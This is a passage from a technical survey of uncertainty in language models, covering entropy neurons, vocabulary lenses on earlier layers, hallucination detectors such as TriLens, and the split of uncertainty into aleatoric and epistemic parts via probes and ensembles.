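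Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the variation. One possible factor is dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the hidden state during training. They compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had a more pronounced set of nearly ignored directions. They did not show that that version also had more entropy neurons.

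Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism differently by replacing the varying denominator in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant and fine-tuning the model to recover. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model, which is strong evidence that these neurons work through normalisation.

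The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, against 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The intervention changed every layer, so the disabled neurons may not be the only cause, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that others contributed. Fine-tuning alone also weakened the neurons in a control model that kept its normalisation.

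### Why hedging lowers the loss

The training loss for a prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token that came next. In the three-coordinate example, the entropy neuron increases the loss by 0.16 nats when B comes next, but reduces it by 1.94 nats when C does. This hedging lowers the average loss across the two cases even if C comes next only one-tenth as often as B.

Stolfo and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's neuron 2378, one of its strongest entropy neurons. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 behaved similarly.

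Part of the measured entropy is therefore a learned hedge. Training strengthens this hedge wherever it lowers the average loss, whether the errors there come from missing facts or from text that is hard for anyone to predict.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. These frequencies are a sensible fallback for a model with no better information. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training data is public, higher-entropy predictions were closer to these frequencies.

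A token frequency neuron shifts each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_t$:

$$\text{logit}_t \;\to\; \text{logit}_t + c\,\log f_t$$

The neuron's activation and weights determine $c$. If $c = 0.1$ and one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the ratio of the common token's probability to the rarer token's is multiplied by $1000^{0.1}$, or about 2. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this can change which token is most likely.

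To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each one, restored the logits along the frequency direction, and measured how much of the ablation's effect on loss disappeared. For the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, about 60% of the effect disappeared. In the two Pythia models, some of these neurons moved the output relative to the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

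One neuron in the smaller Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the output closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that suppressing common tokens has this effect because the model, on average, predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) follow up on the link with frequency, using ablation to find last-layer neurons with an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens. The first finds that a small group of these neurons emerges as Pythia models train. Such neurons could affect how a model handles obscure names, but a large effect on rare tokens doesn't show that a neuron responds to a missing fact.

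### Confidence in repeated text

The most detailed evidence about what activates entropy neurons comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. In the second copy, the model can predict the next token by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Its loss and entropy fell sharply there, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

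They then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so without this neuron the model would be much more confident that the repetition will continue. In natural text with repeated six-token strings, the reduction was at most 20%.

Copying depends on induction heads, attention components that look back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the most important head, neuron 2378's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains hardly any information about which token is being copied, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. Adding the same signal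 to the first copy of the text had little effect, which suggests that other components are involved too.

The neuron lowers the model's confidence because repeated text sometimes stops repeating. This has little to do with missing facts, since the relevant token is already in the model's context.

### Larger and post-trained models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in all five models they examined, which had up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, however, these neurons had shorter output vectors than other neurons, so vector length is not a reliable way to identify them.

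They gave the models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether the answer came from the context, from stored knowledge or from neither. Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed the category for only 0.1% to 1% of prompts. This makes sense because they always took the most likely token, and rescaling all the logits can't change which token that is. However, extreme activations can change the answer too. When they set the neurons near the top of their range in Llama 3 8B, the category changed for 99.5% of prompts.

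Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context in favor of stored knowledge. The evidence that they favor stored knowledge is weak. When the researchers ablated these neurons in Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor stored knowledge switched to the context, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random neurons. But in three of the five models, answers based on stored knowledge switched to the context less often than under random ablation.

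*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning lowers entropy while raising the loss. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence after post-training. They compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in base models with those in post-trained versions of the same models. In each pair, eight to ten of the neurons matched, with nearly identical weight statistics.

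That conclusion goes too far, because they compared only weights. A neuron with the same output vector can add much more or less length if post-training changes its activation. Their selection rule also kept only the quarter of neurons with the longest vectors. If Llama 3.1 8B resembles Llama 3 8B, that rule may have excluded the relevant neurons.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped a post-trained model's hidden states by the entropy of the next prediction and averaged each group. Pushing the hidden states towards these averages barely changed the output's entropy. An internal representation of surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was, did affect the output's entropy. So information about a model's entropy can be readable from its hidden states yet have little influence on that entropy.

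### Whether the hedge responds to missing knowledge

Even so, entropy neurons may also respond to knowledge gaps. Their activations depend on the hidden state, which may contain signs that the model has failed to recall a fact. Failed recall leads to high losses, so training would favor a neuron that lowered the model's confidence in those cases.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *SCIURus*. They tested whether the components that recall an answer in eight Llama and Gemma models also produce the model's uncertainty about it. They measured uncertainty with a probe trained on the last hidden state to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly across 32 attempts.

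They then used causal tracing. For a question such as who owns Google Street View, they erased the input vectors for "Google Street View", which damaged both the answer and the probe's prediction. Next they restored the original hidden state at one layer and token position at a time. If recall and uncertainty share components, each restoration should repair both by the same proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{erased}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{erased}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{erased}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{erased}}}$$

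Here $m$ is the probability of the correct first token and $p$ is the probe's output. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. When whole attention or feed-forward blocks were removed, the change in the probe's output explained less of the variation in the loss of accuracy, with a median of 33%, but it predicted that loss better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

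Teplica and colleagues take this as strong evidence that recall and uncertainty largely share components. If so, information about whether recall succeeded reaches the end of the network, where entropy neurons could use it. But the probe might only measure how strongly the model favors the answer it is forming, right or wrong. Causal tracing cannot settle this, because Teplica and colleagues excluded questions where the correct token had a probability of 5% or less, which removes the most confident errors. They note that the probe may have been tracking the wrong answer in some of those cases. Their interventions are also too coarse to isolate entropy neurons, which make up at most about 0.2% of the last layer's neurons in the models that Tighidet and colleagues examined.

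The experiments on entropy neurons don't compare facts a model knows with facts it doesn't. Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future work, and Tighidet and colleagues count whatever a model answers without the misleading context as its stored knowledge. A direct test would use matched questions about facts a model can and cannot recall, and check whether fixing the entropy neurons at their average activations changes how well token entropy separates the two groups. Worse separation would mean that the neurons' effect on confidence carries information about knowledge gaps, while better separation would mean that it mostly adds noise.

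## Reading earlier layers through the vocabulary

Entropy neurons in the last layer adjust the model's confidence. Hidden states from earlier layers precede that adjustment, so they may contain signs of uncertainty that the final token distribution no longer shows. Several methods test for these signs by projecting earlier hidden states onto the vocabulary.

Token entropy at the last layer takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the token distribution. A score from earlier layers is therefore only useful if it does better than token entropy on the same data. Its usefulness also depends on whether the method needs answers labelled as right or wrong.

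### Three lenses

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the output projection to the hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ as if it were the last:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Reading a layer through the vocabulary gives the ordinary token distribution at the last layer, but at earlier layers it gives a distribution that the model never computes. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing.

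Two later lenses try to account for those layers. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues in 2023, replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the projection. It learns the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ separately for each layer, to bring the readout closer to the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix of averaged derivatives:

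$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Each entry measures how much a coordinate of the last layer's hidden state changes, on average, when a coordinate at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The average covers many prompts and includes both the current position $t$ and later positions $t'$, so the lens reflects words the model may write later as well as the next token. Computing the lens requires text but no labels. Braun and colleagues computed it for one model from 100 prompts.

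Different lenses can give different entropies for the same hidden state. Suppose an earlier layer in the three-token model with two hidden coordinates produces (3, 4). The logit lens gives an entropy of 0.78 nats regardless of what the remaining layers do. The table compares this value with the entropies from the other two lenses, assuming the tuned lens has learned the later layers' effect perfectly.

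| Effect of the remaining layers | Final state | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (−4, −5) | (−1, −1) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Reverse both signs | (−3, −4) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The Jacobian lens misses the first change because adding a constant doesn't affect any derivative. In both rows, the logit lens favors B, but the model eventually gives C a probability of about 0.91. The entropy at an earlier layer therefore depends on both the hidden state and the lens, so it doesn't directly measure how uncertain the model was at that point. It may still help predict errors.

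### Entropies from every layer

In each layer, an attention block and a feed-forward block each compute an update and add it to the hidden state. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to both updates and to the hidden state after the additions, which they call the residual stream. They keep only the entropy of each readout, so a model with $L$ layers yields $3L$ numbers, or 84 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 126 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to separate right answers from wrong ones.

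Updates are changes to the hidden state, so reading them as predictions can give misleading entropies. Normalisation gives an update of (0.03, 0.04) the same entropy as one of (3, 4), although the smaller one barely changes the hidden state. In the three-token model, an update of (2, 0) favors A and one of (−7, 0) favors C, but both have an entropy of 0.66 nats. Two blocks that contradict each other can therefore give the detector the same entropies as two that agree. Yang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding a measure of how much the two blocks' distributions differ at each layer. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006, so accounting for disagreement made little difference to the detector's performance.

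The TriLens experiments used three instruction-tuned models and four question-answering datasets: HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with 10,000 examples sampled from each dataset. Half of the examples were correct, and 80% were used for training. During scoring, the model reads a supplied answer instead of generating one.

TriLens reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 and beat all six baselines in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The strongest earlier method, ICR Probe, a trained detector that tracks how each layer updates the hidden state, scored 0.74 to 0.84. The average token entropy of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.59 to 0.74.

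The comparison with average entropy doesn't isolate the value of earlier layers, because TriLens also benefits from training. Yang and colleagues also report how well the hidden-state entropy of the single best layer detects errors. In four combinations, the best layer is the last, so those four results show how much the other entropies add to final-layer entropy.

| Model and dataset | Final-layer entropy | Hidden-state entropies from all layers | All TriLens entropies |
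|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In the other eight combinations, TriLens beat the best single layer by more than 0.10, and final-layer entropy did no better than that layer. TriLens therefore improves on final-layer entropy, but it needs labels to combine the readings.

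For all three models, TriLens's gain over the best single layer was smallest on TriviaQA, where stored knowledge matters most because the model has no passage to consult. The gain there was 0.05 to 0.11, and the best single layer was the last or second to last.

For Gemma 2, by contrast, the best single layer was one of the first three on both HaluEval (AUROC 0.70) and SQuAD 2.0 (AUROC 0.75). The model can have done little factual recall by that point, so surface features of the examples, such as their wording, may partly reveal which answers are wrong. These features could explain the full results only if the datasets shared them, because a detector trained on one dataset still averaged 0.85 on the others, compared with 0.91 on its own.

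Using supplied answers also makes the results hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that entropy may rise because the feed-forward blocks recall the correct answer while the text contains a wrong one. In that case, high entropy would indicate that the model *has* the fact. A detector could therefore do well on supplied errors but miss those the model makes because it lacks the fact.

### Directions for words of doubt

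Braun and colleagues study reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They measure how far a hidden state leans towards words of doubt, using directions built as follows:

1. They take 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from two published lists. A separate language model sorts the words into ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. "Unclear" falls under ambiguity, for example, and "contradictory" under conflicting evidence.
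2. They use the Jacobian lens in reverse to find a direction for each word. If $w_a$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $a$, with the normalisation weights folded in, the direction is $\bar J_\ell^\top w_a$. Moving the hidden state this way raises the word's logit, according to the lens.
3. Within each category, they average the uncertainty directions and subtract the average of the certainty directions. They then adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to each other.

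Projecting a reasoning token's hidden state onto these directions gives four coordinates, which together map the kind of doubt the token leans towards. For instance, when Qwen3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, the map showed incompleteness where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies this. The map shows only proportions, so even a token with hardly any doubt gets a share of every category.

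The uncertainty score uses only one point on the map, the marker that ends the reasoning. Braun and colleagues scale the four coordinates there to a vector $\hat\alpha$ of length one, compute an alignment $A$, and multiply it by the mean token entropy $\bar H$ over the reasoning:

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \ln^2\!\left(1 + e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\right)}, \qquad S = A\,\bar H$$

The alignment is about 0.63 if the hidden state leans equally towards certainty in all four categories and 2.63 if it leans equally towards doubt. The alignment can therefore change the ranking of two answers only if their mean entropies differ by less than a factor of about four. The scaling also removes the signal's strength, so a faint lean towards doubt counts as much as a strong one.

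The evaluation used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.69. Braun and colleagues therefore also sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and averaged the AUROC within groups, which lowered length's AUROC to 0.52.

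| AUROC | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All answers** | | | |
| Mean token entropy | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| Alignment alone | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.685 |
| Combined score | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.657 |
| **Answers of similar length** | | | |
| Mean token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Alignment alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Combined score | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

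The combined score needs no correctness labels and beats mean token entropy in all six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.057. Part of the difference may arise because the entropy baseline covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. But alignment alone does about as well as entropy on Gemma and better on Magistral, so it seems to contribute. Probes trained directly on hidden states did better on the dataset that supplied their labels, but their AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.22 on others.

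### Whether the word lists impose the structure

A method built from uncertainty words might only detect those words in the reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested this by counting the different uncertainty words in each piece of reasoning. Among answers of similar length, the count had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, well below the alignment's. The combined score also worked just as well on the 77% of Gemma's answers whose reasoning contained none of the words.

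They also worked in the opposite direction, testing whether the categories correspond to anything in the model. For each category, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and had no explicit words of doubt. In one pair, both prompts describe a morning van and an evening van. The ambiguous prompt adds that "It" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, while the clear one names the morning van. They averaged the differences between the two versions' hidden states in Qwen3.5 and read the result through the Jacobian lens.

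"Ambiguous" ranked second among 248,320 tokens for the ambiguity pairs, and "controversial" ranked second for the pairs with conflicting evidence. The incompleteness pairs matched words for "cannot" and "unable to", mostly in Chinese and Russian. The best match for each category was 1.5 to 2 times as strong as for random directions, which produced no meaningful words. This is good evidence that the model represents these situations in a form related to words that express doubt.

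The evidence for four separate kinds of doubt is weaker. The directions from the ambiguity, incompleteness and conflict prompts overlap considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65. The final method sets its four directions at right angles, so some of the separation in the map comes from that constraint.

The incompleteness category also doesn't measure knowledge gaps. In its example prompt, the task is to find a shipping charge, but the handling fee "was never recorded". Training could not supply the fee, because it is missing from the question. None of the example prompts involves a fact that the model should have learned and didn't.

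In another experiment, Braun and colleagues added the directions to the model's hidden states, which made it hesitate even on simple questions. They take this as evidence that the directions affect behavior. But the directions were built to raise the logits of words that express doubt, so some hesitation was to be expected, and the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the directions to represent what it doesn't know.

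### Random mixtures of the last layers

In *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use earlier layers to estimate what they call epistemic uncertainty. For each generated token, they take a weighted average of the hidden states from the last five layers, using random positive weights, and pass it through the output projection. They repeat this ten times with new random weights, average the ten token distributions and compute the entropy of the result.

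This procedure resembles the logit lens because the mixed states come partly from earlier layers. The mixing weights come from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, so the last layer gets a fifth of the weight on average.

The word "epistemic" suggests that the score measures disagreement between the mixtures. In an ensemble of separately trained models, disagreement is a common sign of missing knowledge, because models that learned the same fact should give similar predictions. But the entropy of an average distribution $\bar p$ combines disagreement with the ordinary entropy of each prediction:

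$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p^{(s)}\big) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose two mixtures each split their probability evenly between "lakes" and "landscapes". They agree completely, and the entropy of their average is 1 bit. If one mixture is instead certain of "Sweden" and the other of "Norway", the average also has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. Gao and colleagues' token score is the same in both cases.

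Subtracting the average entropy would isolate the disagreement among the mixtures, but that disagreement would still be hard to call epistemic. The mixtures all come from one set of weights. They differ when the last few layers are still changing the prediction, which could happen because recall is failing or because those layers are improving the prediction. Gao and colleagues say they do not treat the mixtures as exact samples of the models that the training data would support. They prove that the score converges as the number of mixtures grows and that the mixtures stay close together if the layers' hidden states are similar, but neither result connects the score to missing knowledge.

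The complete method also needs answers labeled right or wrong, because it trains a second network to predict errors from the sequence of token scores. Gao and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, in tasks such as inferring why someone posted a message or bought two products together. They counted an answer as wrong if an automatic similarity score rated it too different in meaning from a reference answer. These questions often have several reasonable answers, so some answers counted as wrong may be valid.

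On social media posts, the trained score had an AUROC of 0.631, against 0.578 for mean token entropy. On shopping, they were 0.548 and 0.514, both close to chance. Gao and colleagues removed several parts of the method one at a time, but never the random mixing, so the gains may come entirely from the trained network. Giving the same network the ordinary token entropies would show whether the mixing contributes anything.

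## Separating ignorance from open-ended text

Gao and colleagues' score cannot distinguish two good continuations from two competing guesses at a fact. Neither can any other score computed from a single token distribution. A method needs information from outside that distribution to separate the two cases.

### What one distribution leaves open

Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the text is equally likely to continue with either, those probabilities are correct. If only one token is correct, the model lacks the fact that would decide between them. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases.

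Expressing the difference requires the true distribution $p^*$, the one a perfect model would produce. If the next token comes from $p^*$ and the model predicts $p$, the model's average loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_t p^*_t \ln p_t = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \sum_t p^*_t \ln\frac{p^*_t}{p_t}$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the divergence.

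| Truth | Entropy of the truth | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Low entropy doesn't rule out ignorance either. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Its divergence from the true distribution is zero if the true probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1, but 2.30 nats if the second token is the only right one.

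Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for every prediction over $K$ possible answers. The true distribution could match the prediction, which gives a divergence of zero. It could also put all the probability on the answer with the lowest predicted probability. That predicted probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\ln K$. No function of the prediction can determine which of these distributions is the true one.

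The proof doesn't limit what the truth could be, but in practice the context rules out many possibilities. A person who sees a model split its probability between "Sweden" and "Norway" can tell that it lacks a fact, because a prompt about which country a lake is in has only one right answer. But this inference relies on knowledge about lakes and countries that the probabilities don't contain.

The problem also disappears if every question has exactly one right answer. The entropy of the truth is then zero, and epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the model assigns no answer a probability above 0.5, its epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.69 nats, so high entropy does prove ignorance.

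A model's average loss limits how often its low-entropy predictions can be wrong, but any single one may still be wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats and half of the predictions have an entropy below 0.2 nats. Each of these low-entropy predictions puts about 95% or more on one answer, so it has a loss of at least 3 nats if that answer is wrong. If more than a fifth of them were wrong, their losses alone would push the average above 0.3 nats.

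Tomov and colleagues use these results to explain why entropy does well on question sets such as TriviaQA. By the same reasoning, those sets cannot be used to test whether a score separates ignorance from open-ended text, because their questions are not open-ended.

### A larger model in place of the truth

For ordinary text, $p^*$ is unknown, so Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model's distribution in its place. They train probes on the smaller model's hidden states to predict whether the larger model will be confident. Once the probes are trained, the method needs only the smaller model.

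The main risk is that a probe might merely reproduce the small model's entropy, since the two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens. To prevent this, the researchers trained separate probes on narrow bands of small-model entropy, such as 2 to 3. They labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, below about 0.2, and aleatoric if it fell in the same band as the small model's, and they dropped the tokens in between. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token, because entropy is usually high after a full stop, for example, whatever the text is about.

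Linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best. These results are good evidence that hidden states contain information about the source of uncertainty that entropy does not.

The tokens on which only the large model was confident were often dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could succeed by recognising that the text calls for a date, without detecting that the small model lacks the fact. That would still be useful, because if only one date can be right and the small model spreads its probability over many, it presumably doesn't know the date.

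The reported accuracy is probably higher than a user would get, since real text includes the intermediate tokens that the experiment left out. Each token also gets only one label, although a model can be ignorant of a fact where the text is also open-ended. The approach assumes that the large model is closer to the truth, which is reasonable on average but not for every token.

Ahdritz and colleagues also propose a test that needs no large model and no training:

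1. The small model proposes several candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate, the researchers build a new prompt that contains the original prompt, the candidate, and the original prompt again, with a document separator before each copy.
3. They run the small model on each new prompt and take the lowest entropy among its predictions. If that is low, they count the uncertainty as epistemic.

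A model that lacks a fact should adopt an answer it has just read, while a model that treats several continuations as possible should not. Pairs of answers to the same question show why this could work. Someone who doesn't know whether Vänern is in Sweden or Norway can still be sure that two reliable answers will agree, so Sweden–Sweden and Norway–Norway each have a probability of 0.5. For two tosses of a fair coin, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25. The odds for the first result are 50–50 in both cases, but the first result determines the second only in the Vänern case.

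Ahdritz and colleagues report that the test does better than chance. But language models tend to copy repeated text anyway, as the experiments on entropy neurons showed, so low entropy on the second copy may reflect this tendency rather than a missing fact.

### A perfectly prompted model

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, replace the truth with an idealised version of the model itself. It has the same weights but receives the best possible instruction before every input, meaning the one that brings its predictions closest to $p^*$ on average. They prove that

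$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,p) \le 2\,\|W_U\|\,\|h_{\text{ideal}} - h\|$$

where $h$ and $h_{\text{ideal}}$ are the last hidden states without and with the ideal instruction. A small distance between the hidden states therefore guarantees a small divergence. The reverse does not hold, because the states may differ along directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads.

Nobody can find the ideal instruction by search, so its hidden state is unknown. Bakman and colleagues assume that hidden states are sums of meaningful directions, called features, and that a few features account for most of the distance. They study questions about a supplied passage and choose three features by judgment: whether the model relies on the passage, whether it understands the passage, and whether it answers honestly. They extract a direction for each feature from a small set of labelled examples. At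 test time, computing the score takes only three dot products with the hidden states.

They evaluate the score with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding the worst answers first scores 1. Their method beat unsupervised methods by up to 0.16 PRR and supervised methods given the same amount of labelled data by up to 0.13.

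The theory does not connect this result to missing facts. A single instruction placed before every input cannot supply all the facts that a model failed to learn, so the ideal model would have mostly the same gaps as the real one. If neither model has learned a company's founding date, their predictions could agree perfectly and the bound would be zero. This matters less for questions about a passage, because the prompt contains the answer and the score measures how well the model uses that information.

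### Disagreement between models

In an ensemble of separately trained models, as in Gao and colleagues' mixtures, the entropy of the averaged prediction combines average entropy and disagreement. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a member, the split is

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

Researchers commonly treat the average entropy, the first term on the right, as aleatoric and the disagreement, called the mutual information, as epistemic.

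This interpretation fails if all the members are ignorant in the same way. If two models each split their probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Norway", their predictions are identical, so the mutual information is zero and the formula classifies all of their uncertainty as aleatoric.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, work out how much an ensemble misses. They compare each member's loss with that of a pooled prediction. In geometric pooling, the pool $\bar q$ is the average of the members' log probabilities, converted back to probabilities and rescaled to sum to one. For $S$ members with predictions $q_1, \dots, q_S$, the average divergence from the truth is then

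$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_s) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q_s)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{error of the pool}}$$

They call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, because anyone can compute it from the predictions. The invisible part is the error of the pool, which includes every mistake the members share. The table shows the formula applied to two models that choose between "Sweden" and "Norway", with results in nats.

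| Predictions of the two models | Truth | Average divergence | Spread (visible) | Error of the pool (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The spread is the same in the first two rows, so an ensemble can't determine the total either, but it does give a lower bound. Two models that disagree this much are on average at least 0.51 nats from the truth, whatever the truth is. A single distribution gives no such bound, because it might be exactly right.

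The first row is also a mild version of a counterexample from Tomov and colleagues. They imagine an ensemble whose members are each certain of a different answer, when all the answers are equally likely. The mutual information is as high as it can be, yet the averaged prediction is perfect. They conclude that high mutual information does not imply high epistemic uncertainty. This is right for the averaged prediction, but each member is still badly wrong, and most people use a single model.

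### How the visible part changes with scale

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate these quantities to the training loss. The average loss of a language model consists of an irreducible part, which is the average entropy of the true next-token distribution, and a reducible part, which is the average divergence from it. They argue that the reducible part is epistemic if the model is fully calibrated, meaning that whenever it makes a given prediction, the next tokens occur with the predicted frequencies. Its average entropy then equals its average loss, and

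$$\mathbb{E}\,H(q_X) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

Here $X$ is the context, $Y$ is the next token and $q_X$ is the model's prediction. The last term is the information that the context still contains about the next token once the prediction is known. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still miss all the information the context contains about the next token, for example by always predicting the overall token frequencies.

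If the model is not calibrated, the reducible loss also includes a calibration error, which seems to be small in pretrained models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public model checkpoints, the loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%. But the identity is an average over all contexts, so it does not divide the entropy of any particular prediction into reducible and irreducible parts.

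They measured the spread in several model families, mostly between pairs of models of the same size. In the most controlled comparisons, the models differed only in their random seeds. Spread shrinks as models grow, but invisible error shrinks faster. According to the fitted curves for the Pythia family, a model with ten times as many parameters has 37% less spread and 48% less invisible error. The visible share therefore increases with size, as it did in all six series they fitted.

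Nobody knows the irreducible loss of real text, so how fast the visible share grows is uncertain. Under some plausible estimates of that loss, the share grows only slightly. The measurements of spread do not depend on these estimates.

In another test, they used a larger reference model as a stand-in for the truth, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for the smaller Qwen models. In the larger public models, spread predicted divergence from the reference better than either entropy or a linear probe based on Ahdritz and colleagues' design. If the reference model is a fair substitute for the truth, an ensemble seems to add information that one model's outputs and hidden states don't readily provide.

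The drawback is that each member needs its own pretraining run. Some ensembles use less compute by starting from a shared, partly trained model and continuing its training in different ways. In small character-level models, branching halfway through training lost about 63% of the spread, and the fitted curve predicts a loss of 82% for branching with a tenth of training left. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with full training from the same late checkpoint. Members of such an ensemble may therefore agree only because they share their earlier training.

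Training the members to disagree did not help. A penalty on agreement increased the spread, but mainly by making each member worse.

### A gradient instead of an ensemble

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimate disagreement from a single model. They imagine many plausible models whose parameters lie close to those of the trained one. If a small change in the parameters would greatly change the probability of an output $y$, these models would disagree about it. To a first approximation, and if every parameter is equally uncertain, the variance of the probability across the models is proportional to the squared length of its gradient:

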